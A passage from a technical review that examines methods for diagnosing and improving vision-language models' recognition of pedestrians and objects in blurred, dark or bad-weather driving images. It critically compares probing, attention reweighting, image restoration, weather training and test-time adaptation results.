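A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Theodoridis and colleagues tested for use by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations of the visual tokens, which pushes them towards "no pedestrian". At one or more of the five strengths they tried, the pedestrian disappeared from the description in 47 of 50 images for Ovis2.5 and in every usable image for the other models. The direction the probe found therefore influences what the model writes. However, the change may be less precise than they suggest. In one of their examples, the original description has a stop sign and the altered one has a yield sign.

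Comparing a probe with the model's answers also slightly favours the probe. The probe learns a threshold between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" from 800 labelled images for this question and distance, while the model uses the threshold produced by its general training. A strong bias towards "no" would therefore look like a cognitive failure, although lowering the threshold for "yes" might recover many of the missed pedestrians without retraining.

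When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or averaging may have hidden it. The test sets are also small, so the lower end of the 95% interval is on average about 8 points below the measured accuracy. The use of simulated images is less of a concern when testing whether an object is present, because probes trained only on CARLA images were right on 82% to 98% of 168 nuScenes photographs taken at about 5 m.

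The biggest limitation for this topic is that none of the images were degraded. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided weather that made the pedestrian or object hard to see, and they used night scenes only for the truck's indicators. Only distance makes recognition harder in their study, so it is unknown whether blur and darkness mainly cause perceptual or cognitive failures.

Their image pairs would make the experiment easy. Researchers could blur or darken both images of each pair, then train one probe on clear images and another on degraded ones. If only the second probe works, the information is still in the activations but in a different place, where the rest of the model may not use it. If neither works, the information is probably gone.

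### Emphasising what the model already attends to

Repairs can also help show why recognition fails. Earlier research cited by Theodoridis and colleagues found that VLMs often attend to the right part of an image even when they answer wrongly. Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), developed by Liu and colleagues, tries to exploit this without retraining the model. It uses attention values from a few selected layers to identify the image regions that seem most relevant to the question, then gives those regions more weight when the model answers. VEA should help if the tokens contain the information but the model underuses it, but not if blur has erased the pedestrian.

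Mammen and colleagues applied VEA to the five models they had tested under corruption. On NuScenes-QA, it changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Clear | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +8.0 | +3.2 | +4.4 | +7.3 | +8.5 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.3 | +0.7 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.2 | +5.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
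| Gemma4-E4B | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −4.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −3.8 |

Alpamayo benefits most from VEA but doesn't become more robust to blur. Motion blur lowers its accuracy by 5.8 points without VEA and 6.4 points with it, because VEA raises accuracy slightly more on clear images than on blurred ones. The gain is consistent with Alpamayo making poor use of its visual tokens in all conditions.

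Qwen3.5-9B under glare is the only case where a repair seems to undo the damage itself. VEA has no effect on this model's results on clear images, but it reduces the loss caused by glare from 12.6 points to about 7. This suggests that the rest of the image still held useful information, but the glare drew the model's attention away from it. VEA worsens LLaVA-OneVision's results in every condition, perhaps because the model's attention often lands on the wrong region and VEA then reinforces the mistake.

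On the driving-theory questions of DrivingVQA, Alpamayo gains 7.4 points on clear images and between 6.7 and 7.8 under the four corruptions. Some of this gain may come simply from having more room to reach a conclusion, because Mammen and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens per answer for the VEA run on these questions and 128 for the ordinary run. They list no such difference for NuScenes-QA, where the gain on clear images is just as large, so the limit is unlikely to explain all of the DrivingVQA gain.

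Higher accuracy doesn't always bring more reliable confidence. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo's calibration gets worse with VEA, and its confidence separates right from wrong answers less well. For DriveFusionQA, accuracy hardly improves, but confidence generally becomes more reliable.

VEA usually adds less than a second per question, but on the distance and direction questions of STRIDE-QA it adds about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA. In three seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m. The scores with VEA are not reported separately for existence questions either, so its effect on missed pedestrians, cyclists or signs is unknown.

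### Restoring the image first

If degradation removes information or puts it in a form that the encoder handles badly, the obvious repair is to clean up the image. Xie and colleagues built a system in which a VLM, InternVL2, identifies the corruption and selects a restoration network to match. New restoration networks can be added without retraining the rest of the system.

However, the VLM only chooses the tool. The restored images go to two conventional detectors, DETR3D and BEVFormer, which locate objects in three dimensions. Their average precision, averaged over object classes and six corruptions, is:

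| Detector | Clear images | Corrupted | Corrupted, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 34.9% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| BEVFormer | 41.6% | 20.1% | 25.1% |

Restoration recovers between 22% and 23% of the lost precision for both detectors. The averages don't show whether pedestrians or cyclists benefit.

Some of the remaining loss may come from choosing the wrong network. In the separate test of whether models can name a corruption, InternVL2 was right for 60% of the weather images and 68% of those with motion or zoom blur. Running the system with the correct labels supplied would show how much better it could do with perfect choices, and whether a VLM is worth using here. A small classifier could probably distinguish fog from darkness with much less computation.

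Xie and colleagues argue that the VLM needs to run only when conditions change, because weather stays the same from one frame to the next. This is reasonable for fog, but motion blur can begin and end within a single bend in the road. The restoration network also has to process every frame, which adds a delay even when the VLM is idle.

They suggest restoring images before a VLM answers questions about them, but leave this for future work. Research on restoration itself usually measures something else. *VLM-Augmented Degradation Modeling for Image Restoration Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) uses a VLM to describe the weather damage, and the description guides a network that removes rain, haze or snow. It beats comparable networks on two measures of picture quality. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

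PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the restored and the clean image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR is better, but a high PSNR doesn't mean that the restored image still shows a pedestrian. A pedestrian 28 pixels wide and 96 high covers 0.13% of a Cityscapes image. If a network restores everything else perfectly but replaces the pedestrian with background that differs from the pedestrian by 50 brightness levels, the MSE is 3.2 and the PSNR is 43 decibels. A network that keeps the pedestrian but is off by 5 levels at every pixel gets only 34 decibels.

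A better test would be to ask a VLM whether there is a pedestrian in a clear image, a darkened copy and a brightened version of that copy. Reversing the gamma curve adds no information about the scene, so if the model wrongly answers no for the dark image but yes for the brightened one, the dark image must have contained enough information and the model failed to use it in that form. The test would also need images of streets without pedestrians, because a restoration network that has learned what streets look like could add a figure that wasn't in the scene.

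### Training on bad weather

Yan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages to produce a model called ObsDrive. They first trained it to imitate worked answers to questions about normal weather, by day and by night. They then trained it on fog, rain, sleet and snow using reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score better than the others more likely. The score rewards correct answers and adherence to the required format.

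The clearest results come from the questions about whether a sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. The weather columns cover camera, LiDAR and radar together, and the last column covers the camera alone in all weather:

| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| After the first stage | 65.4% | 60.4% | 38.4% | 37.1% | 53.5% | 46.1% |
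| After the second stage | 68.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 69.6% |

Training on normal weather makes the model worse in sleet and snow. It may have learned that objects are usually visible and kept saying they were visible when they weren't. The second stage more than makes up for the loss, but it changes both the weather in the training data and the training method, so the results don't show which change helped. Reinforcement learning on normal weather alone would be the right comparison.

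ObsDrive may also have learned how this benchmark labels visibility. Its training and test questions come from the same collection of recordings, and the same models produced the labels. The improvement is much smaller on other data. Yan and colleagues tested ObsDrive on DriveBench with four types of question, on clear images and under four corruptions. It beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all 20 comparisons, but by only 1.0 point on average. For perception questions about dark images, accuracy rises from 36.2% to 37.6%.

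On real nuScenes recordings with the camera alone, ObsDrive gains 0.3 points at night and loses 1.6 in rain. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that rain remains a weakness of the camera-only model. Because ObsDrive gains 25 points on one benchmark's camera questions but almost none on other camera images, the evidence that it sees better in bad weather is weak.

The extra training doesn't make the model larger, but ObsDrive writes out its reasoning before every answer, which adds delay while the car is moving. Yan and colleagues don't report separately how often it misses pedestrians, cyclists or signs.

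### Adapting to the conditions before driving

Another approach adapts a trained model to the conditions it is about to face, without labelled examples. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a VLM that outputs the car's future path as a series of coordinates. The model receives camera images, along with LiDAR and radar data rendered as top-down images.

During adaptation, the model predicts each path three times, using only the cameras, only the LiDAR, and all sensors together. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each written path and uses the path with the highest product as the target for further training. If fog has ruined the camera image but the LiDAR still works, the LiDAR path should be the most probable and can correct the others. However, the model can also be confident in a wrong path and then train on its own mistake.

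Liao and colleagues adapted the model on 32 samples and then measured how far its paths were from the ones that the human driver took, and how often they led to a collision:

| Condition | Path error, before | Path error, after | Collisions, before | Collisions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.39 m | 0.39 m | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Dark | 0.57 m | 0.50 m | 0.25% | 0.19% |
| Too bright | 0.41 m | 0.42 m | 0.16% | 0.13% |
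| Snow | 0.42 m | 0.44 m | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Fog | 0.41 m | 0.44 m | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| Rain | 0.41 m | 0.42 m | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Motion blur | 0.40 m | 0.42 m | 0.16% | 0.14% |

Path error falls in the dark but rises slightly in the other five conditions. Darkness is also the only condition in which Liao and colleagues left the LiDAR data intact, which fits the idea that intact data from one sensor can help the model learn to interpret degraded data from the others.

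Collisions fall in all six corrupted conditions, but they were already rare. In the dark, the collision rate drops by 0.06 percentage points, or three or four of the 5,689 frames at each severity level. With added brightness or snow, the adapted model collides slightly less often than on clear images, which suggests that differences this small are partly due to chance.

Adaptation happens before the test, so it does not slow later predictions. However, a car that drives from a clear street into fog would have to adapt the model again or keep using one adapted to the wrong weather.

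These results show very little about recognition. Most frames contain no pedestrian in the car's path, so a model can avoid a collision without noticing anyone. The predicted path can also stay close to the human driver's because the road is straight. Missing a speed limit sign would not cause a collision in this test, and missing a cyclist would cause one only if the predicted path crossed the cyclist's position within the three seconds the test covers.
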